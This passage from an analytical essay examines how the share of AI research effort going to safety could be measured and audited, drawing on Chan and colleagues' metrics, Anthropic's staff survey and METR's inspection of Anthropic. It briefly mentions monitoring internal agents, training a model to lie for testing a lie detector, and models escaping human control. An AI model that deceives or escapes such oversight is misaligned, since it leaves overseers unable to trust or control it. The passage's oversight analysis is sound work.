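| Tests of AI alone | Scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Tests of AI against people | Scores of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |

Neither of the two compute metrics gives a safety share, though they look closest to one. The first divides compute among pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers, so research on deception and research on faster training would both count as experiments. Chan and colleagues want these figures because a shift toward internal inference would suggest that agents are taking over research.

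Chan and colleagues recommend the tests and the surveys for comparing safety with capabilities. A developer could test whether AI is improving as quickly at safety tasks, such as finding a model's weaknesses, as at capabilities tasks. It could also survey staff on whether AI helps its safety researchers as much as its pre-training team. The headcount figures are split by team, so they would also allow a comparison, but Chan and colleagues use them mainly to track how many people remain to oversee AI and whether AI tools widen the gap between the best researchers and the rest.

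Tests and surveys measure how much AI helps each field, not how much effort the field gets. Suppose a survey finds that AI has made both safety and capabilities researchers 50% more productive, in a year when the company moved half of its safety researchers to other teams. Safety would seem to be keeping up, although the company was doing a quarter less safety research than before. Measuring safety's share of labor would reveal the move, but the survey would still be needed to detect differences in productivity.

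The compute metrics have two features that could improve a measure of the safety share. First, Chan and colleagues measure compute in FLOP, the number of calculations performed, instead of chip-hours. A team that reserves 100 chips and leaves them idle adds 100 chip-hours every hour but no FLOP. To inflate its share of FLOP, the team would have to run pointless calculations.

Second, spending measures human and machine labor in the same unit. Suppose a developer spends $800 million on research compute and $200 million on everything else, mostly salaries, and its safety teams account for $30 million of each. Safety then receives 3.8% of compute spending, 15% of other spending and 6% of the total. Calculating the total doesn't require deciding how many agent-hours equal a human hour. But a team could raise its share by paying more for the same chips, and Chan and colleagues warn that price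 changes and waste can distort the spending metric.

### Anthropic's staff survey

Chan and colleagues consider surveys easy to run, partly because Anthropic had already asked its staff whether Claude Opus 4.5 could fully automate a junior researcher's job. A later Anthropic survey shows that such answers are weak evidence.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. In a review that May, METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the lack of detail in the answer options, and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed that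 the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

One miscounted answer can change the result of a small survey a lot. If a developer asked 20 researchers whether they mainly worked on safety and one said yes, the safety share would be 5%. Counting a blank answer as another yes would double it to 10%.

Readers of the Risk Report had only Anthropic's summary of the survey answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review, so outside access can improve a company's figures even when the underlying data stay private.

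### Classifiers for jobs and agent logs

Developers probably already track their compute in detail, because they have to budget for it and reserve hardware months in advance. Chan and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be sorting it into categories. They suggest using one classifier to tag each job submitted to the company's computing cluster and another for the logs of internal agents and chats.

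To measure a safety share, the classifiers would have to tag the purpose of the work as well as the activity. Job records and agent logs would complement each other here. Suppose an agent launches a job that trains a small model to lie. The job record contains the code, data and chip-hours, but it may not show why the model was trained to lie. The agent's log may contain the original request, which was to build a test for a lie detector.

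The log that Dean and Larsen propose would connect these records by linking each research job to the agent that started it and each monitoring job to the workload it monitors. An auditor could then count the monitoring of capabilities agents toward capabilities research.

This log would omit agent transcripts from sessions under "zero data retention," an arrangement in which the company doesn't store what the model reads and writes. The exception covers internal agents as well as customers. For those sessions, an auditor would still have the model, the number of tokens, the account and a pointer to any research jobs the agent launched, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning. If the agent launched no jobs, for example because it spent the session interpreting results, little in the log would show what the work was for. If safety agents kept their transcripts and half of the capabilities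 agents didn't, a classifier that skipped the unreadable sessions would overstate the safety share.

### Confidential reporting

Compute by activity is the only one of the six metrics with a high sensitivity rating. Competitors could use it to learn how many resources a company has and how productively it uses them, and many leading developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest four metrics for this reporting, including both compute metrics.

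Industry-wide totals would be of little use for holding one developer to a pledge. Suppose three developers with equal research compute have safety shares of 10%, 6% and 2%, for an industry share of 6%. If the first rises to 14% while the others fall to 4% and 0%, the industry share is still 6%. Totals also protect confidentiality poorly when few companies report. With only two, each could subtract its own compute from the total and learn the other's.

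A percentage reveals much less than the amounts behind it. A competitor who learns that safety used 6% of research compute still doesn't know how many chips the company has. Anthropic published that percentage in September 2026, but a month later its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Developers could publish the percentage and report the chip-hours confidentially to an auditor or a government. The auditor could then tell the public whether the amount of safety compute had risen or fallen, without disclosing the amount.

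### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's inspection of Anthropic is a good test of what outsiders can learn with unusual access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica adds that METR saw employee surveys.

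*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's assessment that lists further data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, including the training compute for each, as well as forecasts for a future model. METR didn't test Anthropic's unreleased models itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it neither requested nor received access to them.

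METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

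When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate concerns capabilities, so it can't show whether safety research also sped up.

Access to private documents made a difference. In its public August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. "Not yet two" and "about two" both fairly describe 1.97, but they leave readers with different impressions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic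 risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence METR saw but could not describe. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

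### The missing check on safety's share

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's inspection was supposed to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the inspection, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore did not confirm Anthropic's 2026 estimate that safety used 6% of research compute.

Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the decision. The midpoint of the inspection was about September 20, three days after Anthropic published the 6% figure, but "midway" is too vague to establish whether the decision came before or after publication. In the same post, Anthropic said it planned to have independent evaluators monitor such metrics. It may have postponed the check instead of abandoning it.

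METR could have roughly checked the share of compute that went to safety by drawing 1,000 jobs at random from Anthropic's log, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours. If the true share were 6%, the estimate would fall within about 1.5 percentage points of it 95% of the time, which is precise enough to tell 6% from 3%. At 15 minutes per job, the check would have taken 250 hours, less than a quarter of the roughly 1,100 hours METR spent on the inspection. This assumes that the log was complete and that METR had Anthropic's exact rule for what counts as safety.

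Redaction would have been less of an obstacle here than it was for the acceleration estimate, because METR could have confirmed or disputed the 6% in one sentence without mentioning any project or number of chips.

The dropped check supports one of the objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026), which came out before METR's findings. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of the inspection team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

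METR's public report that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold is some evidence of METR's independence. METR took no payment for the inspection, though it accepted free tokens. But an evaluator's independence doesn't help with a question that the company has removed from the inspection. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

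Anthropic has since widened METR's access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace in October, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. With that access, METR could still carry out the check if Anthropic agreed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The objection is strong for a claim such as "our models are unlikely to escape human control" but weaker for a safety share, which is a number for a stated period that auditors can check against a log. A developer would still have to publish its counting rule in enough detail for two auditors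 to classify the same job the same way before the number was fully checkable.

### Which records an outsider could sample

Every unit needs some kind of record, and the records differ in how much they leave to the developer:

| Unit | Record an outsider could sample | What still rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Payroll and team lists | Who counts as safety staff |
| Compute | Job logs and cloud bills | The purpose of each job |
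| Tokens | Usage records for each model and account | The purpose of each session, and which tokens count |
| Agent-hours | Agent transcripts with times | The purpose of each session, and whether waiting counts |
| Parallel instances | The same transcripts at chosen moments | The purpose of each session, and which moments count |
| Quality-weighted output | The research results | The purpose and worth of each result |

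Cloud bills are useful for checking a developer's own records because another company issues them. If a developer's job log adds up to 80 million chip-hours but its cloud providers billed it for 100 million, an auditor knows to ask about the other 20 million. Checking is harder for chips the developer owns, because the auditor would need to count the hardware or look at its electricity use. An auditor could also use bills from rival AI developers to find research agents that run on those rivals' models.

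Internal token use is easy to record, but the developer usually keeps the records. An auditor could compare a sample of those records with the compute the models used. If the safety team's account showed a billion tokens but its models had run for only a few minutes, one of the two records would be wrong.

Agent transcripts are the most detailed record. If transcripts record the time of each step, an auditor can recalculate agent-hours under any rule, for example by excluding all waiting time or including subagents' hours. The developer's choice of rule then matters much less, because outsiders can apply the same rule to every company. Transcripts are also the most private of these records, and a company may not keep them all.

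Quality-weighted output is the hardest metric to audit, because an auditor can confirm that a paper exists but can't determine its quality from logs. Staff surveys have the same weakness, since confirming what people answered doesn't establish whether they were right.

Every row requires a judgment about whether work counts as safety. Auditors could have confirmed the chip-hours labelled as safety work during OpenAI's 2026 training pause and still disagreed about what the compute was for. Sampling makes such disagreements manageable because auditors can discuss a few hundred actual jobs.

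### Reporting duties in law

The legal duties that Chan and colleagues describe do not require developers to report a safety share. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of pre-training compute for the systems it covers, but this figure doesn't show how a company divides its research between safety and capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They can do this without disclosing how many chip-hours, agent-hours or people they devote to safety.

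In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that companies start by including their compute disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under the California law. As soon as possible, the disclosures would move somewhere with real liability, such as financial reports, or a regulation would require them directly. They treat that regulation as a future step, which suggests that they knew of no law that already required companies to disclose even the broader split between capabilities and other work.

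They expect liability to change behavior inside the company, because a chief executive and board who could face penalties for a false figure would want their staff to check it first. They also want each disclosure to state that the company isn't using outside compute for capabilities research or misclassifying such research. Leaving that research out would then make the statement false, whereas otherwise it might pass as an oversight.

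The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR's inspection showed that an evaluator working with a company doesn't necessarily check the safety share.

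Congress could also demand the records without passing a new law. Mowshowitz endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report and everything else the company knows. A subpoena could cover the job logs behind the 6%, but it would produce a figure for only one company and one period. Showing whether safety is keeping up with capabilities requires repeated figures calculated under the same rule.
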